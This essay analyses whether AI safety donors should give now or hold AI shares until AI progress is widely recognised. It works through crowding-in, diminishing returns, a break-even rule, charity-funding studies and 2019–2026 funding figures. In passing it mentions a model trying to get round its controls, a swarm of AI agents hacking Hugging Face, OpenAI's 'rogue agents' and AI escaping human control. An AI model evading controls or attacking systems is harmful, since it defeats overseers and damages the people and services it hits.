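# Does money for AI safety lose value once AI progress is obvious to everyone?

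## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to work?

Safety money is money spent to reduce the risk of very bad outcomes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It pays for research, policy work, institutions and preparation for emergencies. Some donors own assets that gain value as AI advances, so they can either sell and give now or hold and give what may be a much larger sum later. One objection to holding is that the assets pay off when AI progress becomes obvious to everyone, and by then governments, large funders and AI companies may bring far more money to AI safety than any early donor has. The donor would then have more to give, but each dollar would do less good.

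### What the money buys, and why some donors hold AI shares

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives examples from its ten years of grants in this field. Some grants fund work that shows what AI systems can do. A Stanford researcher used one to create Cybench, a set of hacking tests that evaluators run on new models before release. Other grants pay for safeguards, such as Redwood Research's work on keeping a model under control even when it tries to get round the controls. The rest bring more people into the field through programmes such as MATS, which trains researchers and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

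Such grants can take years to prove useful. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach, as Ben Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and had given it $36 million the previous November. A donor who first offered the money in July could not have built an experienced team in time to help.

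Marginal value is the good that one more dollar does, given what people already spend. It can be low even in a field where the average dollar does a great deal of good. Michael Dickens, in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), compares alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) to drawing ideas from an urn. Researchers draw the most promising ideas first, so each further draw tends to be worth less, which economists call diminishing returns. Dickens adds that when there is a long time to go, someone else would quite likely have drawn the same idea later, in which case funding the early draw made less difference than it seemed.

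AI-linked assets are holdings whose price rises with AI progress or with belief in it, such as shares in chipmakers, AI companies and technology companies with large AI laboratories. Some donors hold these assets because they founded such a company or work for one, and others because they expect high returns. Donors can also hold them for a charitable reason. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran coined the term "mission hedging" for holding assets that pay most when a donor's cause most needs money. *Mission insurance* (American Economic Association, 2019) gives the example of a foundation that fights smoking and buys tobacco shares. If the tobacco company wins weaker advertising laws, its share price rises and the foundation has more money to fight smoking, whereas if the company goes bankrupt, the foundation loses money it no longer needs.

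Hauke Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (2018) illustrates the argument with invented numbers about climate change. A foundation with $1 million faces two equally likely futures, one with mild warming and one with severe warming. Ordinary investments earn it $50,000 in either. Fossil-fuel shares earn $10,000 in the mild future and $60,000 in the severe one, so they earn less on average. But $1,000 of climate spending buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild future and 100 in the severe one. The foundation therefore buys an average of 3,050 years of healthy life if it holds fossil-fuel shares and 2,750 if it holds ordinary investments. Hillebrandt thought donors worried about AI might buy technology shares for the same reason. Fossil-fuel shares do better in this example only because a dollar does ten times as much good in the severe future, and people who object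 to holding AI shares deny that anything similar is true of AI.

### The argument in four premises

A few terms make the objection precise. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Recognition is the point at which a given group (investors, the public, governments, donors) accepts that transformative AI is near. Crowding in is the arrival of other people's money after recognition. The window is the period in which safety spending can still change the outcome. The argument then runs:

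1. AI-linked assets gain most of their value at recognition.
2. Other money crowds in at recognition.
3. The new money lowers the marginal value of safety money.
4. By then, little of the window is left.

So the gains reach the donor after most of their use has passed.

The objection needs premise 1, plus either premises 2 and 3 together or premise 4 alone. Premise 4 is enough because, even if nobody else gave money after recognition, the time left could be too short for the gains to be useful. Premise 1 is always needed because a donor whose shares rise early can sell early. Suppose investors accept that transformative AI is near, and governments and other donors accept it three years later. A donor who sells at the start of those three years has more to spend while safety money is still scarce, so the objection fails. For it to hold, investors must accept that transformative AI is near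 at about the same time as everyone else, or later.

Premise 3 also depends on where the new money goes. A government that spends heavily on military AI may leave safety research as poorly funded as before.

Premises 3 and 4 cover three reasons why a late dollar might do less. The simplest is that other people have already funded the best work, so the donor's dollar goes to the next-best project. This is good for the world as a whole. We can check whether it has happened by looking at budgets and at how many good proposals remain unfunded.

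Late money can also lose value because too little time is left. Many results have a lead time, a delay between spending and result that extra money does not shorten. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a post for the grantmaking group Manifund, Carol N (2026) says new organisations need time to work out what to do and to build internal trust and external legitimacy. A commenter, Denkenberger, added that growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories also take time. Even if a project like this has no funding, it can be a poor use of a late dollar because it would finish after the outcome was settled. The relevant evidence is how long comparable projects took, compared with forecasts of how much time is left.

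Money may also lose value because the people in charge have already made the decisions that mattered. Carol N's biggest example of a use for money now was the 2026 American election, with an expected $20 billion of spending. A donation in 2027 can't change who won. Hillebrandt saw the same possibility for climate change, where fossil-fuel shares might keep rising after it was too late to do anything about warming. The main evidence on this is when legislatures passed their laws, when companies settled their designs and rules, and how hard those decisions are to reverse.

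Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, combined these claims in a passage that Denkenberger quoted under Carol N's post. Mowshowitz wrote that by the time the gains arrive, either people have already lost, or they are winning, in which case funding is abundant and the points of highest leverage have gone. A rise in safety budgets would support the claim about abundant funding, but it would not show whether the points of highest leverage had gone.

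### The break-even rule

Let V0 be the good that a dollar does now. If the donor holds the dollar instead, it grows into R dollars by some later date, and each of those does an amount of good V1. Spending now achieves V0. Holding achieves R × V1. Holding wins only if

R × V1 > V0, or, dividing both sides by V1, R > V0/V1.

In words, the asset has to grow by a larger factor than the one by which marginal value falls.

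Suppose a donor's asset grows tenfold. If the marginal value of a dollar falls to a fifth of its current level over the same period, each dollar held does twice as much good as a dollar spent now (10/5). If it falls to a twentieth, each dollar held does half as much good (10/20), even though the donor is still ten times richer.

All four premises could therefore be true and a donor could still do better by holding, because the argument also requires marginal value to fall by a larger factor than the money grows. Separate causes of decline multiply, which helps the argument. If new money cuts marginal value to a quarter, and lack of time cuts what remains to a third, marginal value falls by a factor of 12, which is more than a tenfold gain can offset. On the other hand, the rule does not require V1 to be lower than V0, and Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists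 Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), make a case for spending most of the money once AI does most AI research.

In this rule, R should be what remains after taxes and the costs of selling. V0 should include whatever early spending makes possible later. Carol N argues that this part is large, because money given now helps start organisations that can use further gifts one to five years from now, and gives donors practice in telling good grants from bad. V1 is a single number only for a donor who is small relative to the field, because a very large donor's spending lowers the marginal value of further donations. Since nobody knows R or V1 in advance, a donor should compare V0 with the average of R × V1 across possible futures, which depends on whether R and V1 tend to rise together.

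### Where the argument comes from

The crowding-in premise goes back to at least 2014. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord compared a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or even days, with a slow one that lasts years or decades. In a slow takeoff, they expected worry about AI to spread until public support matched or exceeded support for work on climate change, which could mean perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They concluded that researchers should generally aim their work at fast takeoffs, where fewer others would help and extra effort would count for more. But they also argued that work done late in a slow takeoff could be several times more valuable, because researchers would have a much better idea of what they were dealing with.

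In the forum post *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now*, Milan Griffes (2019) argued that donors should invest now and give later if they think slow takeoff is somewhat likely, and likelier than fast takeoff. He assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) will come by a slow takeoff if it comes at all. In that case, he reasoned, research labs at publicly traded companies, such as Google and Microsoft, will push the frontier forward, and shareholders of the companies that invent and deploy the new abilities will receive a large share of the returns. Investors in those companies would therefore earn outsized returns on the way to AGI. He advised people who expected a fast takeoff to donate at once or retrain as alignment researchers.

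A commenter whom others in the thread call Richard pointed out that none of Griffes's four premises covers what the money could buy later. The donor must be able to use the larger sum well enough to make up for the opportunities missed while waiting. Richard used the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At the end of those four years, a donor might have twice the money but only one or two years to spend it on safety. If R is 2, holding the money is worse than spending it early once its marginal value falls by more than half. AI shares might well outperform the economy, which would raise R, but the donor would still have only a year or two. Griffes agreed that the premise was missing and said he was somewhat confused about where, in a scheme based on economic growth, AI systems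 would begin to escape human control.

Another commenter saw that the two sides of the break-even rule have a common cause. The neglect that may make AI shares cheap also makes AI philanthropy a good deal. After a boom, a prescient investor may own a larger share of the world economy and still supply a much smaller share of the money that people direct at influencing AI. I find no stronger point in the thread

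 than this one, because it means that a donor cannot treat a high expected R as a free-standing reason to hold. If R is high because few people believe in transformative AI, then V0 is probably high for the same reason, and both advantages fade as belief spreads. The commenter still thought investing a reasonable default for people who were unimpressed by the available projects or expected to be better informed later. Griffes replied that he had been writing as a small donor who weighs gifts against his own savings, and that for a fully altruistic donor, giving to AI causes at once looked very good if the current opportunities were sensible bets.

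In a further reply, a commenter argued that in a slow takeoff people would watch the economy double in four years, see many strange things happen and start to worry. Those already worried in 2019 might then supply only a very small fraction of the money for reducing AI risk. This applies Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning to donations, and the commenter likewise took it as a reason to give more weight to fast takeoffs. But the commenter also said that a slow takeoff might leave a lot more for safety money to do.

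One commenter in the thread also stated the break-even rule in words: the companies' growth rate must exceed the rate at which the marginal cost of doing good rises, as people use up the easiest opportunities and delayed good works lose the chance to compound. This commenter thought the condition was probably false. The reply was that the economy would probably grow faster than that cost, because the gains from AI seemed unlikely to spread evenly. Neither side gave figures. Much of the remaining discussion was about whether share prices already reflected the prospects of AI, which affects R but not what the money could later buy.

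In February 2021 Griffes added an update saying that, after more thought, he now felt confident he could use the gains well enough to make up for the opportunity cost. He had earlier considered building a formal model, but the update gives only his conclusion.

Carol N's post of August 2026 gives figures for the newcomers' money. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait for the billion to grow tenfold. But other donors, with about $100 billion a year waiting to come in, also hold AI shares, so their money grows tenfold too. The donor who waits then gives $10 billion out of a total of $1 trillion a year. Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of total funding, which waiting reduces from one half to about one hundredth. In the break-even rule, R is therefore 10 and V0/V1 is 500.

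The rise in share prices doesn't contribute to that result, because it raises all the donors' wealth alike. The damage comes from the increase in funding from $2 billion a year to $100 billion a year, which would happen even if AI shares never rose again. Many of the donors had recognized AI progress long before and had already committed to give, but they held wealth in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that they could not yet sell. In this version of the argument, the new money arrives because they get the chance to sell.

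## How much does other people's money lower the value of one more dollar?

Carol N's example assumed that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of total funding. That amounts to a guess about how fast returns diminish, and milder guesses are possible. A formula lets us compare them. Let S be total yearly spending on AI safety from every source, and let V be the marginal value of a dollar. Suppose that

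V = k × S^(−e)

where k is a constant and the exponent e sets the speed of the decline. If e is 0, the last dollar does as much good as the first. If e is 1, doubling S halves V, which is Carol N's assumption. In general, a 1% rise in total spending lowers marginal value by about e per cent.

The last column of the table applies the break-even rule to a donor whose asset grows tenfold while yearly spending rises from $1 billion to $40 billion. A number above 1 means that holding the asset is better than spending now.

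| Exponent e | Marginal value if spending doubles | Marginal value if spending rises 40 times | Good done by holding, relative to spending now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls 2 times | falls 40 times | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | falls 1.6 times | falls 13 times | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | falls 1.4 times | falls 6 times | 1.6 |

The two options are equally good when the exponent e is about 0.62. People who agree about how much money is coming and how well the shares will do can therefore favor different options if they disagree modestly about e.

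### Where the exponents come from

The figure of 1 matches a 2026 guess by Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety and philanthropy, that doubling AI safety philanthropy from about $1 billion a year would roughly halve its marginal effectiveness. One reason is that donors fund the best people and organisations first. The other is that the first hundred people in a field take up its most important problems, so the hundred who bring it from 900 to 1,000 would have less important problems to work on even if everyone were equally skilled.

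Stein-Perlman also judged the remaining opportunities to be several times worse than the average grant, which gives a rough check. When e is below 1, the formula implies that the marginal dollar does (1 − e) times as much good as the average dollar. If "several" means three, e is about 0.67, and if it means five, 0.8. Both values are a little lower than 1, but the guesses would be consistent if returns diminish faster now than when the field was small.

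The figure of 0.7 comes from a 2022 model of AI safety spending by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer. In their model, yearly spending on research adds to the stock of research in proportion to spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending gives 1.23 times the progress. The gain from one more dollar therefore falls as S^(−0.7), where S is yearly spending. Cook and Corlouer were 90% confident that the 0.3 exponent lay between 0.1 and 0.6, so e could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. If spending rises fortyfold, marginal value falls fourfold when e is 0.4 and 28-fold when e is 0.9. For money that buys influence over AI developers, they guessed at a steeper decline, with e at 0.8.

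None of these numbers was measured. Cook and Corlouer used their own judgement to set the research exponent, though they suggested that someone might estimate it from citations or from the votes that posts receive on a research forum. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* says more generally that there is no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) changes over time.

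The assumption that one exponent holds from $1 billion to $40 billion is also a strong one. Stein-Perlman was guessing about a single doubling, and a fortyfold rise is more than five doublings. Marginal value might drop suddenly once donors have funded every competent team, or it might level off if someone finds a use for money that can absorb billions. The table shows how much depends on e, but a donor can't use it to estimate e.

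### When every donor holds the same shares

So far we have treated growth in S as unrelated to the donor's own asset. In AI safety the two are hard to separate, because many other donors also own AI shares.

Take the extreme case. All the money for AI safety comes from people who hold the same asset, and each year they spend a fixed fraction of what they own. If the asset grows by a factor R, so does total spending, and marginal value falls by a factor of R^e. Each dollar held has become R dollars, so compared with spending now it does

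R × R^(−e) = R^(1−e)

times as much good. When e is 1, the answer is 1 whatever R is. The shares can rise tenfold or lose most of their value, and the donor who held will do exactly as much good as if they had spent the money at the start, because everyone else's budget has moved by the same factor. With a tenfold rise, holding does twice as much good as spending if e is 0.7, and about three times as much if e is 0.5. So common holdings wipe out the whole return only at e = 1, but at lower exponents they still wipe out most of it.

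Holding is less worthwhile if money also comes from outside this group. Suppose newcomers multiply total spending by N, apart from any rise in share prices. Holding then does R^(1−e) / N^e times as much good as spending now. When e is 1, this is 1/N, so holding is worse than spending now if there are any newcomers. When e is 0.7 and the shares rise tenfold, holding is worse once newcomers multiply spending by more than about 2.7.

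N also includes newly saleable wealth, like the locked-up shares in Carol N's example, where R is 10 and N is 50. For a small donor in that position, holding does one fiftieth as much good as spending now if e is 1, about an eighth as much if e is 0.7, and a little under half as much if e is 0.5. Holding does less good in every case, but how much less depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured.

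Few fields get all their money from one kind of asset. Suppose that half of S comes from AI shareholders, half comes from governments and donors whose budgets don't depend on AI shares, and e is 1. If the shares rise tenfold, total spending rises to 5.5 times its old level. A dollar held in AI shares then does 10/5.5, or 1.8 times, as much good as a dollar spent now, while a dollar held in cash does less than a fifth as much. If the shares fall to a fifth of their original price, total spending drops to 60% of its old level. The dollar in AI shares then does a third as much good as a dollar spent now, and the dollar in cash does 1.7 times as much.

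The economist Philip Trammell helped design a fund that invests donations for later use. He expected it to do the most good after a sharp spike in need or a fall in other funding, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021). Someone who owns the same shares as the rest of the field is badly placed to help when funding falls, because their own money shrinks at the same time.

### Donors with different patience

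The common-holdings result assumes that other donors spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year. In practice, they choose when to spend, and they may change their timing once they know what everyone else is planning.

If one person controlled all the money for AI safety, they could compare the value of a dollar in each year and move money between years until no change helped. With several donors, each one's best plan depends on what the others do, which economists call a game. Trammell raised this point against Cook and Corlouer's model, which gives a single funder the whole budget.

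*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models donors to a public good (something that benefits people whoever pays for it) who differ in patience, meaning how much they care about later benefits compared with earlier ones. In the simplest version of the model, the more patient donors spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

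An example with invented numbers shows why. An impatient donor has $6 million and a patient donor has $4 million. Each can spend now or later, the money earns nothing in between, and e is 1. The patient donor cares about both periods equally, while the impatient donor cares only a third as much about good done later as about good done now. If the impatient donor were the only one, they would spend $4.5 million now and keep $1.5 million for later. But if they know the patient donor will wait, they spend all $6 million now. The patient donor then spends $4 million later, when each dollar does 1.5 times as much good as it would have done alongside the impatient donor's $6 million.

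Waiting was the right choice for the patient donor. If they had spent half their money at once, the impatient donor would have adjusted their own spending, and the totals would have been $7.5 million now and $2.5 million later. Because the patient donor waited, the totals are $6 million now and $4 million later, which is closer to the even split they wanted.

The patient donor's $4 million raised later spending by only $2.5 million, because the impatient donor no longer saved $1.5 million for that period. One private donor's money partly crowded out the other's. Trammell finds that this gives less patient donors a first-mover advantage, because they can spend early and leave the later period to somebody else.

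In Trammell's model, patient donors gain most from acting on their patience when they hold a small share of the starting money. As that share shrinks towards zero, the ratio of what they achieve to what they would achieve if they had to behave like everyone else typically grows without limit. This is because an impatient majority leaves very little money for later, so each dollar still available then is worth a great deal.

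This case for holding depends on other people's money running out. Suppose a third donor arrives in the later period with $30 million. A dollar spent later would then join at least $30 million, while a dollar spent early would join only $6 million. The patient donor should spend all $4 million early, even though they care about the later period as much as before. They should wait only if their money would more than triple in the meantime. The objection to holding AI shares concerns a case like this, where most of the money arrives late, so patient and impatient donors should both spend early.

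Donors can also look patient because of their empirical beliefs. In *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*, Cook points out that someone who thinks transformative AI is far away, or who expects excellent opportunities shortly before it, will want the field to spend less now even if they share everyone else's values. Cook himself wants the field to spend more now, mainly because of when he expects AGI to arrive. He would almost certainly want less spending now if he thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive this century.

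Cook describes a patient donor as someone with a higher bar. If a large funder will pay for every project above a certain standard, a small donor who pays for one of the best projects only saves the large funder money. It can make sense for the small donor to wait until the large funder has run out. A donor who hopes to gain by waiting therefore needs to identify when good projects will go unfunded, and explain why the money that arrives once AI progress is obvious will not pay for them.

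Cook suggests a trade between two donors who disagree about when to spend. The one who wants more spending now can direct the other's gifts for a few years, and later give or invest their own money as the other prefers. Both can end up better off by their own standards.

### Substitutes and complements

All of this assumes that the dollars in S are substitutes, meaning that they fund the same work and each one makes the next worth less. But much of the money that arrives after recognition may not be a substitute for the donor's own.

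In the earlier example, total funding rises from $1 billion to $40 billion. If only a quarter of the new $39 billion goes to work that the donor might have funded, the relevant total rises to $10.75 billion. Marginal value then falls by a factor of about 11 instead of 40 if e is 1, and about 5 instead of 13 if e is 0.7. The share of new money that goes to such work therefore matters about as much as the exponent does.

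New money can also be a complement, meaning it raises the value of what the donor pays for. If a government opens an institute with 200 posts for people who can test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and only 50 people are qualified, a donor who had already paid to train another ten has filled ten more posts. Without the institute, some of those ten might have found nothing useful to do, so the government's money made their training more valuable.

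The early donor benefits here, though. A donor who still held AI shares when the institute opened could pay to train people, but the training would take as long as it always does. In the break-even rule, the government programme has raised V0, the value of spending now, which counts against holding. A donor who waited benefits from a complement only if late money can quickly supply what is missing, as it might if the institute had plenty of staff but too little computing time.

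The nearest evidence from research funding comes from American universities. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) tracked 3,460 science departments or similar units at 266 institutions from 2010 to 2014. A 1% increase in federal funding was associated with 0.41% more funding from nonprofit organisations and 0.47% more from industry. An earlier study by Abigail Payne, reviewed in *Do funding sources complement or substitute?*, found that an extra dollar of federal research funding raised private donations to research universities by about 65 cents.

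One possible explanation is that public money pays for staff and equipment that later projects can use, which makes a department a better place for other funders to put their money. Another is that all the funders are choosing the same promising topics. Lanahan and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and their models failed a standard check on the validity of the method. The pattern is still some evidence against the idea that research funders usually withdraw when a government starts funding the same work.

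### What happens to private giving when governments pay

If existing donors do give less when newcomers arrive, S rises by less than the newcomers contribute, so marginal value also falls by less. Economists have tried for decades to measure how much government grants to charities reduce private donations.

In the classic theory, donors care only about how much a charity has to spend. Taxes that fund the charity therefore replace their gifts, and they give a dollar less for each dollar the government provides. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that this no longer holds when people have other reasons to give, such as the "warm glow" of giving itself. A grant can even attract donors by showing them that a charity is good or by covering a project's starting costs.

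The effect is hard to measure because governments and donors respond to the same events. After a hurricane, both give more to the Red Cross, so a simple comparison would suggest that the government's money had attracted the donations. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) avoids this problem by using changes in grants that are unrelated to need. It uses the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much federal money the state's charities receive but should not otherwise affect private gifts.

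Their data came from the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, between 1985 and 2002. The simple comparison showed no effect. With the seniority method, each dollar of grants reduced private gifts by about 76 cents. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly 18 cents to $1.34, and seniority was a fairly weak predictor of grants. The estimate also depends on which charities are in the sample. It rose to $1.23 when Andreoni and Payne added charities that had never received a government grant.

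Most of the fall in donations happened because the charities cut their fundraising. For every $1,000 of grants they received, they spent $141 less on it. Each fundraising dollar had been bringing in more than $5, so the cut cost them nearly $800 in gifts. Apart from this effect, donors gave slightly more, if anything.

Canada shows a similar pattern. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, used records from more than 13,000 charities and found that individuals would have given more as government grants rose if fundraising had stayed the same. Andreoni estimates that total crowding out was close to 100% of the grants, and that weaker fundraising caused 64% of it.

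*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) offers the cleanest comparison. It studied 5,071 applications to a British National Lottery programme that scored each proposal before a committee chose the winners, so it could compare charities that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. The grants did not crowd out other income. Among charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million a year, there was some sign that each £1 of grant money raised total income by more than £1, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award. Most applicants wanted to start something new, so a young AI safety organisation probably has more in common with them than with an established American social-service charity.

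These conflicting results are typical. In *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled the existing studies and found that about two thirds of the estimates showed donations falling as government support rose, while one third showed them rising. An extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in non-experimental data. The effect may also depend on how much the government gives. *Government Funding of Private Voluntary Organizations*, which covers American aid charities from 1947 to 2005, found that government money attracted donations until it made up about a third of a charity's revenue and displaced them after that.

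For AI safety, the type of donor probably matters more than the average estimate. A few large funders who study the field closely have supplied much of its money, and they learn little from a government grant. Andreoni and colleagues cite evidence that other foundations cut their support when a charity wins a government grant, and one explanation they discuss is that those foundations also learn little from the grant.

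Some funders also respond when other people's money is withdrawn. PBS's *Private donors raise more than $125m to fund aid programs* reports that the grantmaker GiveWell gave $34 million in direct response to the American cuts in foreign aid. Ordinary donors seem to have reacted differently. Bond's *How government aid cuts influence generosity in the UK and Germany* (2026) reports that people's own motivation to give appeared to weaken, although around 80% of British respondents and 90% of German ones said philanthropists should help fill the gap.

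Most of these studies also track the income of individual charities, whereas the argument about AI safety concerns a whole cause. *Government and charity funding of cancer research* draws this distinction for medical research. When a charity wins a grant, a donor may move their money to another charity with the same aim. The first charity's lost donations then look like crowding out, but spending on the cause has risen by the full amount of the grant.

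Scale limits their use even more, because crowding out can offset only a small share of a sum many times larger than the field. Suppose private donors give $1 billion a year to AI safety and a government adds $400 million. If 75% crowding out applied to the whole field, donors would withdraw $300 million and the total would rise only to $1.1 billion. With e at 1, marginal value would fall by 9%, compared with 29% without crowding out. But if the newcomers bring $39 billion, the existing donors can withdraw at most the $1 billion they were giving. Total spending is then at least $39 billion, and marginal value falls about as far as it would if they had kept giving.

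Governments can respond to private money as well, which reduces the value of giving early. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026) models a public authority that divides its budget among programmes according to fixed priorities. If the authority can move its own money after a gift, it treats the gift as an addition to the whole budget. A programme that normally gets 10% of the budget then gains only $1 million from a $10 million gift, because the authority moves $9 million of its own money elsewhere. A donor can avoid this by paying for work the government was not going to fund, because the government then has no money there to move.

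## Has private giving to AI safety grown with the AI boom?

Private donors are on course to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they gave in 2025. Most of the increase comes from people who have funded the field for years. The new fortunes at Anthropic and OpenAI are many times larger, but little of that money has gone to AI safety so far. Giving up to December 2026 is therefore only a partial test of the crowding-in premise.

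### Yearly giving since 2019

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which mostly spends the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, according to an overview on the forum LessWrong cited in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. That was 12% of all its donations and an average of $42 million a year. In 2023 it gave $46 million, according to the same overview.

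Coefficient Giving's own figures start later and are higher. In the September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The total for 2026 should exceed $1 billion, including $352 million committed in August alone.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, gives smaller sums. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects SFF's yearly totals and lists what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The last column of the table shows the totals from that list.

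| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Thirteen funders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | no yearly figures | about $11m a year | no figure |
| 2023 | $46m (outside count) | $33m | no figure |
| 2024 | $168m | $41m | no figure |
| 2025 | $351m | $35m | $566m |
| 2026, expected | over $1bn | $64m | $1.85bn |

Coefficient's giving probably grew less between 2023 and 2024 than the figures suggest. The 2023 figure of $46 million is an outsider's count of grants, while the 2024 figure of $168 million is Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and bringing people into the field. If both used the same definition, 2024 would account for half of everything Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given to AI safety since 2017. The definition stays the same from 2024 onwards, and the figures rise sixfold in two years.

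Funders also commit money before it is spent. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Part of the billion dollars for 2026 will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later. Yearly spending, S in the formula for marginal value, has risen less steeply than the figures in the table.

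SFF's totals include other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the grantees based on their websites and puts the AI share at 86%, or about $30 million.

Many of the numbers in the last column are Manifund's best guesses, and the table counts some money twice, for instance when Coefficient funds another grantmaker. The 2026 total includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation. It also includes a $200 million target that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, has since removed from its website, and a $100 million goal from the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors. Without those three funders, giving still grows by a factor of about 2.6.

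The 2025 total may be too low, though. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023 ($9–15 billion) was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, when Coefficient gave half as much as it did in 2025. Either Manifund's list omits some funders or the two estimates define AI safety differently.

### Mostly the same donors

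An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, published in July 2026, reported that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly interested donors.

SFF's giving stayed between $33 million and $41 million a year from 2023 to 2025, the three years after ChatGPT's release. It rose in 2026 because Moskovitz joined as a second donor with $29 million. Tallinn's part of the main round was $34 million, about what SFF had given the year before. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also among the donors to Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

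Newer donors include Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who set up a foundation in 2023. In September 2026 he committed €50 million, to be spent over three to seven years. Astralis had raised more than $60 million for the year by August. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have materialised.

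So far, most of the growth has come from existing donors spending faster. Coefficient Giving says it sped up mainly because its staff now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because they are preparing for a wave of new philanthropic money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

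Stein-Perlman expected AI safety philanthropy to rise from $1 billion to about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's staff could sell their shares, and possibly sooner as other funders planned for that money. The thirteen funders are already close to $2 billion. If well-informed funders spend early because they expect newcomers, the marginal value of a dollar can start to fall before the newcomers give anything. That lowers V0, the value of a dollar now, and narrows the gap between spending now and spending later.

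### The money that is waiting

Stein-Perlman estimated in 2026 that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy at the company valuations of the time, mostly from people with Anthropic shares. Someone Stein-Perlman considers reasonable estimated about $40 billion, and the two had not worked through their disagreement.

Stein-Perlman concluded that there was about 30 times as much money as AI safety organisations could spend. Stein-Perlman reasoned in part that spending $1 billion a year for eight years would require only about $2 billion today, because the money would be invested until it was spent. That is right if investments double every year, since a donor would need $1 billion for the first year, half a billion for the second, and so on. At a return of 7% a year, the donor would need about $6.4 billion. $100 billion would still cover that 15 times over, and $40 billion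 would cover it six times.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, described a "third wave of American philanthropy" in a May 2026 essay. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that a year would provide about $37 billion for all causes combined. She thought the yearly figure could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors paid out faster.

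In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation in July 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, checked these numbers and found perhaps $400 billion in assets and a payout of around 10% a year reasonable as orders of magnitude. Both figures are very uncertain, because the assets depend on the value of two companies and nobody has seen philanthropy grow like this before. Even $40 billion a year would add less than a tenth to American charitable giving, though it is about five times what the Gates Foundation gives annually.

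These totals include giving to all causes, not just AI safety. Safety spending would rise from $1 billion to $40 billion, as in the earlier table of exponents, only if nearly all the new giving went to safety. The $100 billion a year in Carol N's example is also the top of Ransohoff's range for giving to all causes. Stein-Perlman's pool is about $100 billion, a quarter of Berger's $400 billion, and spending a tenth of it each year would come to about $10 billion a year.

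### What the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have promised

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Those grants equaled about one four-thousandth of its assets, although the foundation had existed in its present form only since October.

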